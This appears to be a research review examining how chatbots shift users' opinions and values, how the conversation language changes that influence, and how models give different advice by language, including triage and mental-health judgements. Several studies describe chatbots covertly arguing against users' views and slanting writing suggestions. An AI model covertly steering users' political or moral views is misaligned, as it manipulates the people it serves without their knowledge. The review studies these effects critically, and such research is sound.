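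These experiments show that people can take on a position without anyone openly arguing for it. But the suggestions were deliberately one-sided, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

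Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to listen to an argument.

This is the most realistic experiment on the subject, and it should lower expectations about how much a slight slant changes political opinions. But its result depends on both how well the covert arguments worked and how often people encountered them. An argument that moves people by five points but reaches only one user in five produces the same average as one that reaches everyone and moves them by one point. A language effect on answers about work or family could reach users more often than an argument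 about one economic policy, because people may ask about those subjects more.

### Awareness and warnings

People are poor judges of whether an AI has influenced them. In a study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most people who used a biased writing tool called it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had affected their thinking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others straight after it, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

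Labeling a text as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most of them believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive with or without a label.

One kind of warning did make people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their own party reduced persuasion by 28%, and the transcripts show that they pushed back more. Because ChatGPT was correcting a misconception, people who resisted more also kept more of it.

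Pushing back may explain why this warning worked when others failed. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed everyday questions with a language model, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

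If that explanation is right, a warning helps when it gives people both a reason and a chance to argue. People chatting with a hostile political opponent have both, while people using a writing tool that finishes their sentences have little to argue with. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, but they give no reason to expect a general notice about bias to protect users from a language effect. Better-designed notices, which a later section covers, might do more.

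### Moral verdicts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few results in a language other than English. The participants, 53 young adults in Hong Kong, used Chinese throughout and talked with a model from ByteDance's Doubao family. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated how immoral they found eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly.

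After each rating, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot and then rated the scene again. For four scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below, and picked one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes again.

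| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None (neutral chat) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The effect appears to have lasted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues say that it grew, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation. They also report very large effect sizes, up to *d* = 1.6 for the immediate change. These are large partly because the ratings the chatbot tried to raise all started in the lower half of the scale, and their small spread inflates *d*. The raw shifts, of about half a point and 1.2 points, are easier to interpret.

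The design also has a problem. Ratings are noisy, so someone who gives an unusually high or low rating will tend to give a more typical one next time. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so this drift would look like persuasion and would still be there two weeks later. In the neutral condition, high and low ratings are mixed together, so the drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random for every scene would have made the test cleaner.

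Opinions about how much the wrongdoer deserved punishment changed less consistently. An overall effect appeared just after the conversations and was gone two weeks later. The woman with the job offer might similarly come to think it more wrong to leave her parents without thinking any worse of a friend who left hers.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to persuade them, but someone could notice it and still like the chatbot.

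### Value priorities

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to how people ordinarily use a chatbot for advice. The researchers asked 200 adults in the United States to advise the people who wrote three real Reddit posts. One post resembles the case of the woman with the job offer. The writer could take a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. The other two posts are about a teenager whose stepfather wants him to study law and a young man who plans to leave home although his family relies on him.

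The experiment had three phases. In each, participants read a new dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and completed part of a values questionnaire. AI appeared only in the second phase:

- 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each) for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers told the models to help people think, without recommending an action or arguing for any value.
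- 50 people read a fixed text on the same screen and couldn't reply to it. The same three models had supplied the material for the text, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire builds on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It contains 57 short portraits of people who care about different things, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers split it into three sets of 19 portraits, so nobody saw a portrait twice. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, and divides the circle into four groups:

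- *Openness to change*, such as independence and new experiences
- *Self-enhancement*, such as achievement and power
- *Conservation*, such as security and tradition
- *Self-transcendence*, such as care for others and concern for fairness

Openness to change and self-enhancement together make up *personal focus*. Conservation and self-transcendence make up *social focus*. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their score for each group. What remains shows which values matter most to that person relative to the others. They then calculated

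personal focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

The weight for each group is the number of portraits in it. A score of zero means a person gives personal and social values equal importance, and a positive score means they lean towards personal values. The researchers estimated the effect of a conversation by taking the change in a chatbot group's average score between the first and second phases and subtracting the change among the people who only read.

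All four groups began slightly more socially than personally focused. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than with the fixed text (effect size 0.51), 0.38 more with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 more with Gemini (0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of that size would move someone from the middle of the sample to above roughly 64% to 69% of it. Most of the change was in self-enhancement. Participants gave more weight to values such as achievement but hardly lowered their ratings for concern for others.

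The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The chatbot groups differed from the readers by between −0.06 and 0.08 points. Their scores had fallen partway back to where they started, and a rise in the readers' scores closed roughly a third of the gap. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a lasting difference of about 0.2 points.

People who talked to a chatbot changed more than people who read AI text about the same dilemma, which is good evidence of influence. But Rahman and colleagues did not measure which values the models' replies expressed, so this is not evidence that participants adopted the chatbot's values. Rahman and colleagues suggest that participants moved towards the individualism that other researchers have found in such models. All three models moved people in the same direction, which is consistent with this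 explanation.

But conversing itself could have had the same effect. People in the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second phase than the readers. They also had to send messages to an attentive assistant, which might make people feel more capable or ambitious regardless of what it says. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but neither the amount they reused nor how much they liked or trusted the model explained how far their values moved.

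To show that people take on a chatbot's values, researchers would need to give some people a model that stresses career and others a model that stresses family, and find that their priorities move in opposite directions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for a single policy. The researchers assigned 336 American adults to discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same facts, but one stressed values that favour lower spending, another stressed values that favour higher spending, and the third was neutral. People's preferences moved in the intended directions relative to the neutral chatbot.

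Emphasis alone can therefore change an opinion, which matters because much of the difference between languages is in emphasis. However, a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured lower spending, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured higher spending. Some of them became more committed to their original position. The study was small and exploratory, and it lost 178 of its 514 recruits before the analysis. Its chatbots also had a goal, unlike those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and Wise and colleagues measured a policy preference, so nobody has yet shown that a model's emphasis changes a user's broader priorities to match.

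### Behaviour

There is less evidence about what people do after talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI that argued for donating gave 21 pence more, on average, than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected neither effect.

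Chatbots can also influence how people talk to each other. In Song and colleagues' experiment, participants who had prepared with a chatbot that always agreed with them then used more agreeable language with a human partner. This is a reason to take differences in tone, such as Claude's greater warmth in Hindi, seriously, although Song and colleagues did not compare languages.

These are small acts with little at stake. None of the experiments followed people through a decision as important as moving away from their parents, where family and friends would also have a say and the person would have days to think.

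### Why the estimates differ so much

The results range from almost nothing to a shift of 21 points. Openness may explain some of this variation, since Velez and colleagues found a far larger effect when the chatbot argued openly. But covert influence can also be strong, at least for a short time. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' covert writing tool moved opinions by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, close to the 13 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for open argument.

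The amount of time spent on the topic probably explains more than whether the chatbot argued openly. People who used the biased writing tool spent the whole task on the topic it was biased about, and the open conversations also stuck to one subject. The covert chatbot could argue its position only when the topic came up. Because Velez and colleagues' open conversation was also the more focused one, their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Testing a chatbot that argued covertly but at length about one policy would help to separate them.

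The topic also matters. Teng and colleagues picked scenes that people find moderately immoral, so ratings could move either way, and few participants would have had a settled view about a teammate who passes the ball only to his friends. On economic policy, people may have formed their views over years of news and argument. By this reasoning, a language effect should matter more on questions that are new to the user than on ones they have argued about many times. The woman with the job offer, for example, may never have had to choose between a career and her parents.

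The size of the change also depends on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month for ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months and lost less than a tenth of its size in two weeks. The effect may well fade faster at first, but a shift that lasts two or three weeks, as in Teng and colleagues' experiment, could still nearly disappear within a year.

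Shifts in value priorities seem to fade much sooner, since the effect in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was gone within one short task. The questions used in the two studies may partly explain the difference. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenes again, so people could remember the chatbot's arguments and their own last rating. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits, so a shift would have had to carry over to a different problem. People's value priorities also normally change over years, and a ten-minute chat may only bring some values to mind for a while.

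A language effect is most worrying when a user asks directly about something they haven't thought through, gets a long answer that leans one way, and makes a decision soon afterwards. One example is someone who asks how to vote in a referendum and fills in the ballot that evening. Another is the woman with the job offer, if she has to reply the same day. A shift in her opinion could determine what she does even if it fades within a week.

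Someone who asks for advice in the same language for years may keep getting the same slant, and each answer could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. But Velez and colleagues' result suggests that eight weeks of occasional exposure has little cumulative effect. Tadepalli also argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world, despite its success in experiments. That is reassuring about deliberate campaigns, but a language effect would be harder to spot because it needs no campaign and could reach everyone who asks in that language.

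## Does the language of the conversation change how far people are influenced?

It is not yet clear whether a chatbot influences people more in one language than in another. The most direct test would have people ask an ordinary chatbot the same question in two languages where its stances already differ, then measure their views. None of the studies in this section did that, so their evidence is indirect. They show that chatbots can persuade people in Polish, and probably in Hebrew, and that bilingual people respond differently to a model's expressions of doubt in their two languages.

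Language could matter in two ways. The woman with the job offer might get different advice depending on which language she uses, and might be swayed toward whichever advice she gets. Or she might get the same advice in both languages but find it more convincing in one.

### Persuasion outside English

The largest experiment in a language other than English took place before Poland's 2025 presidential election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates. The conversations in Poland were in Polish, while those in Canada appear to have been in English. Afterwards, people said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

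The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival. For example, 3.1 means that support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people whose chatbot argued for her.

| Country | Participants | Candidate | Difference in support | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | 2,306 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
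| Canada | 1,530 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | 1,530 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The effects were larger in both Poland and Canada than in the United States, so the Polish language probably isn't the reason. American voters may have had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris. The Polish and Canadian intervals overlap too much to tell which group was easier to persuade.

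Stopping the model from citing facts cut its effect on candidate preference by 78% in Poland and by more than half in Canada, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. A model that can cite fewer facts in some languages might therefore be less persuasive in them, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran an experiment entirely in Hebrew. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 bot, or read short paragraphs written by one or the other. When they answered again, those who had talked to the bot changed 19.2% of their answers, and those who had talked to a person changed 23.6%. Readers changed their answers at similar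 rates, 18.4% for the bot's paragraphs and 21.2% for those written by people.

These percentages overstate the influence, because some people change a yes-or-no answer when asked twice, and every group in the experiment was exposed to someone else's views. Comparing questions on which the bot disagreed with the participant with those on which it agreed gives better evidence, because the researchers chose the bot's opinions at random. People in the live conversations changed their answers more often when the bot had disagreed with them.

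These studies and the Hong Kong experiment on moral verdicts, which used Chinese, make it unlikely that AI persuasion works only in English. They don't show whether AI is more persuasive in one language than another, because the experiments used different topics, participants and measures of opinion.

### How bilingual people read a model's confidence

A fairer comparison has the same people respond in both of their languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) did this for phrases that express different levels of confidence, such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely".

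The study first had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and state their confidence. When GPT-4o expressed near certainty, it was wrong about 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It also hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English. Japanese users might therefore seem better protected against trusting the model too much.

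In the second part of the study, bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of a model's answer, and decided whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They did this in English and in their other language. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this greater reliance cancels out the protection from the extra hedging. A likely reason is that hedges are so common in Japanese that people don't take them as a sign of real doubt.

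This is good evidence that language changes how people use a model's answer, since each person served as their own comparison. But the questions were about facts, and relying on a model for the capital of Kiribati is very different from adopting its values. If the pattern extends to advice, a chatbot that tells the woman in Japanese that it "thinks" she should stay near her parents might sound firmer than the English translation, so the same advice could influence her differently in each language.

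### Reliance that carries over from one language to another

People may also judge a model in one language by their experience in another. For *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 32 bilingual writers to produce two adverts for the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote the English advert first. The most persuasive adverts earned a bonus. The writers could use a writing tool based on Llama 3.1 8B, which follows instructions better in English than in Spanish.

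People who started in English used the tool's most popular feature, which drafted new text on request, 28 times for their English adverts. People who had already written in Spanish used it only 10 times, although the English model was the same. Their English adverts also resembled the AI's text less. Biswas and colleagues conclude that these writers had generalised from the weaker Spanish tool to the English one.

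The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The group that started in English used the drafting feature more for both its English and its Spanish adverts. This fits the explanation, since a good first impression could have lasted just as a bad one did. But with 16 people per group, the same pattern could also appear if the English-first group happened to include a few more people who were keen on AI. The writers' own ratings of the tool don't show which explanation is right, because Biswas and colleagues found them difficult to interpret.

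A second experiment tested whether these habits affected readers. The researchers gave 720 people in the United States £1.50 each, showed them a text about the WWF in their native language, and let them split the money between themselves and the charity. Participants gave about 72p on average. Adverts by writers who had started in English raised no more than those by writers who had started in Spanish. However, the choice of text hardly affected donations. Even adverts written entirely by AI raised about as much as the charity's own mission statement, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a small difference between the two groups of writers.

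Readers could not tell which adverts an AI had helped to write, but Spanish-speaking women who thought an AI had written the advert gave 73p on average, while those who thought a person had written it gave 94p. English speakers showed no such difference. Some groups may discount a message more when they think it comes from an AI. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, and the result comes from one of several subgroups, so it is only a reason to do more research.

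Biswas and colleagues measured how much people used a tool, not how much its values influenced them. In the experiment on preparing for a discussion, people trusted a chatbot less when it opposed them, but changed their opinions more. The clearest consequence of lower use is lower exposure. A bilingual person who gives up on a chatbot after poor answers in Spanish will also see less of its stances in English. Biswas and colleagues didn't give anyone different value stances in the two languages, so their experiment doesn't show whether a stance someone picks up in Spanish stays with them when they switch to English.

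### What else changes with the language

Comparing Indians who use a chatbot in Hindi with Americans who use it in English would confuse the effect of the language with differences between the people. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) show how much those differences can matter when the language stays the same. They asked 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

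The suggestions improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians'. They also led Indian participants to write more like Americans, even about their own food and festivals. Agarwal and colleagues measured what people wrote, and someone who accepts a suggested sentence about Diwali doesn't necessarily value the festival differently afterwards. The experiment also didn't compare languages. But the results suggest that a chatbot with the same stances in every language could still affect its users unequally, because those stances are further from some users' own views.

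Studying bilingual people avoids much of this problem but creates another. Psychologists have reported that bilingual people can answer questions about values differently depending on the language of the questionnaire. One possible reason is that each language reminds them of the people they speak it with and the places they use it. The woman with the job offer might give her parents more weight when she answers in the language she speaks with them. If she seems more family-minded after talking to a chatbot in that language, the language alone may explain the difference.

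People also choose their language partly by topic. In Bush, Minnaar and colleagues' *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. English dominated both, but 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about food and culture were in Spanish or the local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Differences between languages in ordinary chat logs may therefore partly reflect differences in topic. Bush and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users reacted badly to a chatbot that mixed languages unpredictably. This is a reason to use only one language per conversation in an experiment.

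The language a chatbot uses might also suggest where it comes from. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models …*, tested origin separately from language by telling 403 American adults that the same model was either American or Chinese. People trusted the supposedly Chinese model's intentions less before the conversation, but it changed their attitudes about as much as the supposedly American one did. Perceived origin may therefore be a minor concern, though the study tested only one model, and a real change of language gives users many more cues than a label does.

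### An experiment that would separate language from stance

To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to vary the language and the model's values independently. Researchers could recruit people fluent in both Hindi and English and randomly assign each person one of the two languages and one of three chatbots, which makes six groups. One chatbot would put career first, another would put family first, and a third would talk about something unrelated.

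Suppose participants then rate how much weight the woman should give her parents, from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal). The averages below are invented.

| Conversation language | Career-first chatbot | Unrelated conversation | Family-first chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Hindi | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

If the ordinary chatbot put career first in English and family first in Hindi, a study of that chatbot alone would find averages of 2.5 and 3.5. It would be tempting to blame the whole gap of 1.0 on the difference in stance. The other groups make it possible to break the gap down:

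The gap between people who talked with the career-first chatbot in English and people who talked with the family-first chatbot in Hindi is 1.0. The career-first chatbot's influence in English accounts for 0.5 of this gap, and the family-first chatbot's influence in Hindi accounts for 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the difference between the languages after an unrelated conversation.

So 0.2 of the gap would exist even if the chatbot had never mentioned the subject. The table also shows that changing the chatbot from career-first to family-first raises the average by 1.0 in English but only 0.6 in Hindi, so people are less responsive to its stance in Hindi. A study with only two groups could not detect this difference.

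Researchers need to choose the language of the questionnaire as carefully as the language of the conversation. If participants give their first ratings in English and their second in Hindi, any difference in how they answer in the two languages will look like persuasion. Researchers could ask everyone in one language, but participants might recall a stance less easily in an English questionnaire if they encountered it in Hindi. Randomly assigning the questionnaire language as well would test this, but it would double the number of groups.

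The answers also have to be equally good in both languages. Otherwise, a Hindi answer might fail to persuade because it is clumsy, and the researchers would mistake the chatbot's weaker Hindi for a difference in how easily people are influenced. Bilingual judges could check the answers beforehand for fluency, level of detail and strength of stance. A literal translation of "I think", for example, may not express the same degree of doubt, as Rathi and colleagues' results show.

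*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that would be close to the one described above if it included a second language. In it, 1,523 people each considered four policy topics, such as gun control and taxes. The researchers varied whether the model's position was liberal or conservative, and whether it was explicitly told to take that side or behaved as it normally would. They also included a neutral condition and one with no conversation. The paper warns that a model's position on a topic can differ from its average ideology, so researchers need to measure the chatbot's stance on each question, in each language, before they predict which way it will move people.

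Such an experiment is feasible but would need a fairly large number of bilingual people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, detecting the difference between 1.0 and 0.6 would take about 200 people in each of the four groups with a slanted chatbot. This assumes the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Asking each person about several topics and measuring their opinions beforehand would reduce the number of people needed. Biswas and colleagues chose Spanish partly because bilingual writers are very hard to recruit online for most other languages.

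### How large a gap to expect

A simple calculation shows what a language effect might do to opinions. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers in language A favour a position and 40% oppose it, while in language B the shares are reversed. Each reader sees one answer and moves 0.5 points towards its side on a five-point scale. The average changes are

A: (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.4 × 0.5) = +0.1

B: (0.4 × 0.5) − (0.6 × 0.5) = −0.1.

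The two groups end up 0.2 points apart. This is much less than the 0.5 points each person moved, because most of the movement within each group cancels out.

In this case, if the chatbot's answers vary at random each time someone asks, a person who asks once in each language will get conflicting answers 52% of the time, and a person who asks twice in the same language will get them 48% of the time. Any one user will find the effect of language hard to notice because chance alone produces almost as many conflicts, but the average answers still differ between the languages.

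The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Each answer moves people by half a point.** The biased writing tool had an effect of about this size, but it was one-sided by design. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, a model with no instruction to persuade shifted opinions by 0.37 points on that study's scale. Ordinary advice could have a smaller effect.
- **Answers for and against are equally persuasive.** If they aren't, the gap is the difference between the two shares (0.2) multiplied by the sum of the two movements. Movements of 0.7 and 0.3 would therefore still give a gap of 0.2.
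- **Uptake is the same in both languages.** If readers in language B moved only 0.25 points, the gap would shrink to 0.15.
- **People move even when they already agree with the answer.** Earlier experiments suggest that they may not. If half the readers in each group already agreed and stayed put, the gap would be 0.1.
- **Everyone asks, and every answer takes a side.** If only one person in ten asked the question, the gap between the two whole populations would be 0.02.
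- **The groups start with the same opinions.** Random assignment can ensure this in an experiment, but speakers of two languages often start from different places.

The gap shrinks further as the effects fade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month, which would leave a gap of 0.07 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about half remained after a month in a British experiment, which would leave 0.1 points. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months, only about 0.03 points would be left. All these experiments tested deliberate persuasion. The effect of ordinary advice might fade faster, as the shift in value priorities did.

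A smaller gap is also much harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 1, a study would need about 400 people per language to detect the initial gap of 0.2 points and about 3,500 to detect the 0.07 points left after a month.

Repeated questions could partly offset the fading. Suppose people ask every month, each new answer moves them as much as the first, and a third of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. The gap just after each answer would then approach

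0.2 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.3 points.

If half the effect lasted, the gap would approach 0.4 but, under these assumptions, would not exceed it even after years of use. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that later answers influence people as much as the first, and people may stop responding to advice they have already heard.

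## How can the differences harm users whose opinions do not change?

The language a user writes in can leave them worse off even if their opinions don't change. The chatbot may play down a serious symptom, describe another country's rules, or turn down money the user would have taken. In one test with the same symptoms in each language, a model sent the patient to the emergency room in 30% of its English answers but in none of its Hindi or Japanese answers. This finding and the others in this section come from model outputs, some of them in simulated decisions and negotiations. The differences could harm people, but none of the researchers followed users to see whether harm occurred.

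### One business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic's example of one business plan judged in Hindi and in Russian shows how these differences could harm users who ask for ordinary advice. The example is hypothetical, but it fits Claude's tendency to be warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian.

Suppose the plan is for a bakery that has to sell 300 loaves a day to cover its rent and wages, and the owner hasn't checked whether there is enough demand. The Hindi reply might start with praise for the recipes and the location, and include a suggestion near the end that some market research could be useful. The Russian reply might start with a question about where the figure of 300 comes from. The Hindi-speaking owner could reasonably conclude that the plan is nearly ready and sign the lease. The Russian-speaking owner might first spend a week counting customers at a nearby bakery, or might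 decide that the idea is hopeless and drop it.

Neither owner has taken on a new value, and both may care about security and independence as much as before, yet one has risked savings on an unchecked number. The other owner could also be the one harmed. If the neighbourhood would have bought 400 loaves a day, the Russian speaker may have given up a good business, while the encouraging reply did no harm. Which owner gets the worse service depends on the plan, so average scores for warmth and rigour can't show which one it is.

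The action a chatbot recommends can also change with the language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) put 600 questions from an English-language advice forum to eight models, in English and twelve other languages. The questions were about colleagues, friends, partners and family, and the models had to choose whether to confront the problem, step back from it, or take a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in the other languages, and a less direct approach 52.0% of the time in English and 57.6% in the other languages.

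A five-point shift is small, but it could matter to someone whose colleague keeps taking credit for their work. Won and Hu did not test whether the gentler advice suits speakers of the other languages better, so their result does not yet show that the difference harms users.

The case for harm is clearer when the advice is worse in some languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* found that models' answers to everyday questions about subjects such as health and business scored lower in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Another model did the scoring, so a bias against Hindi text could have produced part of the gap. But when some answers were translated between English and Hindi, those first written in English still scored higher in Hindi than those first written in Hindi scored in English. The models tested were small or medium-sized open ones,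 and the gap may be narrower in the best current models.

### Judgements about mental health

A lower estimate of how severe someone's mental illness is could delay treatment. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in both English and Chinese. They gave the models questionnaires about stigma and two practical tasks.

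Psychologists use these questionnaires to measure people's attitudes. One item reads "It would make me feel inferior to ask a therapist for help." On that questionnaire, where 5 is the most stigmatising score, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, and Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20. Nearly all the other questionnaires showed a gap in the same direction. However, Xu and Hu asked each question 100 times with the models' randomness set to its minimum, and they appear to have counted the repeats as separate observations, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. A model's answer about feeling inferior is also weak evidence of how it would treat a patient.

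The practical tasks are closer to real use. In the first, the models read conversations between a user and a chatbot about a fictional person with mental health difficulties, and judged whether each one contained stigmatising content. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen3 caught 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. False alarms were rare in both languages, so a company that used either model as a filter would mainly err by letting stigmatising content through, and it would let more through in Chinese.

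In the second task, the models rated the depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and only 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. The shift was largest for moderate and severe cases, where an underestimate is most dangerous. For minimal and mild cases, the models tended to overestimate in both languages, but less in Chinese, so the Chinese ratings were closer to the correct label. In both languages, both models chose the right level less than half the time.

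Xu and Hu machine-translated the posts from English into Chinese. A second translation system gave broadly the same pattern, which makes a translation fault less likely. Still, Chinese speakers may describe depression differently from English speakers, and the experiment didn't test how well the models would perform on posts originally written in Chinese.

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, found a similar gap in responses to a single message from a friend who has trouble concentrating and no energy. They varied the language and the country separately and collected 800 pairs of ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3's was 70 in English and 46 in Chinese. GPT-4o's ratings of how depressed the friend was hardly differed (68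 in English and 67 in Chinese), but DeepSeek-V3's averaged 63 in English and were exactly 40 every time in Chinese.

The models were told to answer as a person from China or the United States would, so their ratings may partly be guesses about what such people say. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese–English bilinguals also held more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read about them in English, so the models may have learned a real human pattern. But someone who asks whether a friend needs help wants a good judgement. If the model instead imitates other people's reluctance to see a therapist, however accurately, the friend could go without a therapist they need.

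### The same symptoms in six languages

The emergency-room result comes from *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026). The patient is 38 and has had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can have a harmless cause or be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong gave the case to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages, then repeated the test with an added sentence that placed the patient in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room.

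| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 in every language, so a lower severity rating does not explain its advice to the Hindi-speaking patient. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and follows that country's habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. Two other tests support this. When an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the model recommended the emergency room only 7% of the time, and when one placed the patient in Mumbai, it never did. When the model first translated the Japanese prompt into English, it recommended the emergency room 37% of the time, so it probably had not misread the Japanese.

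The model's inference about the patient's country can't be the whole explanation, though. Every patient in the right-hand column is in the same country, yet the rates run from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Perhaps the model treats Chinese speakers in the United States as having no regular doctor, but Wong did not test this. The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctor judged which recommendation was right. Even so, a patient in San Francisco who writes in Hindi and doesn't mention the city could get much less urgent advice than one who mentions it.

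### Decisions made for the user

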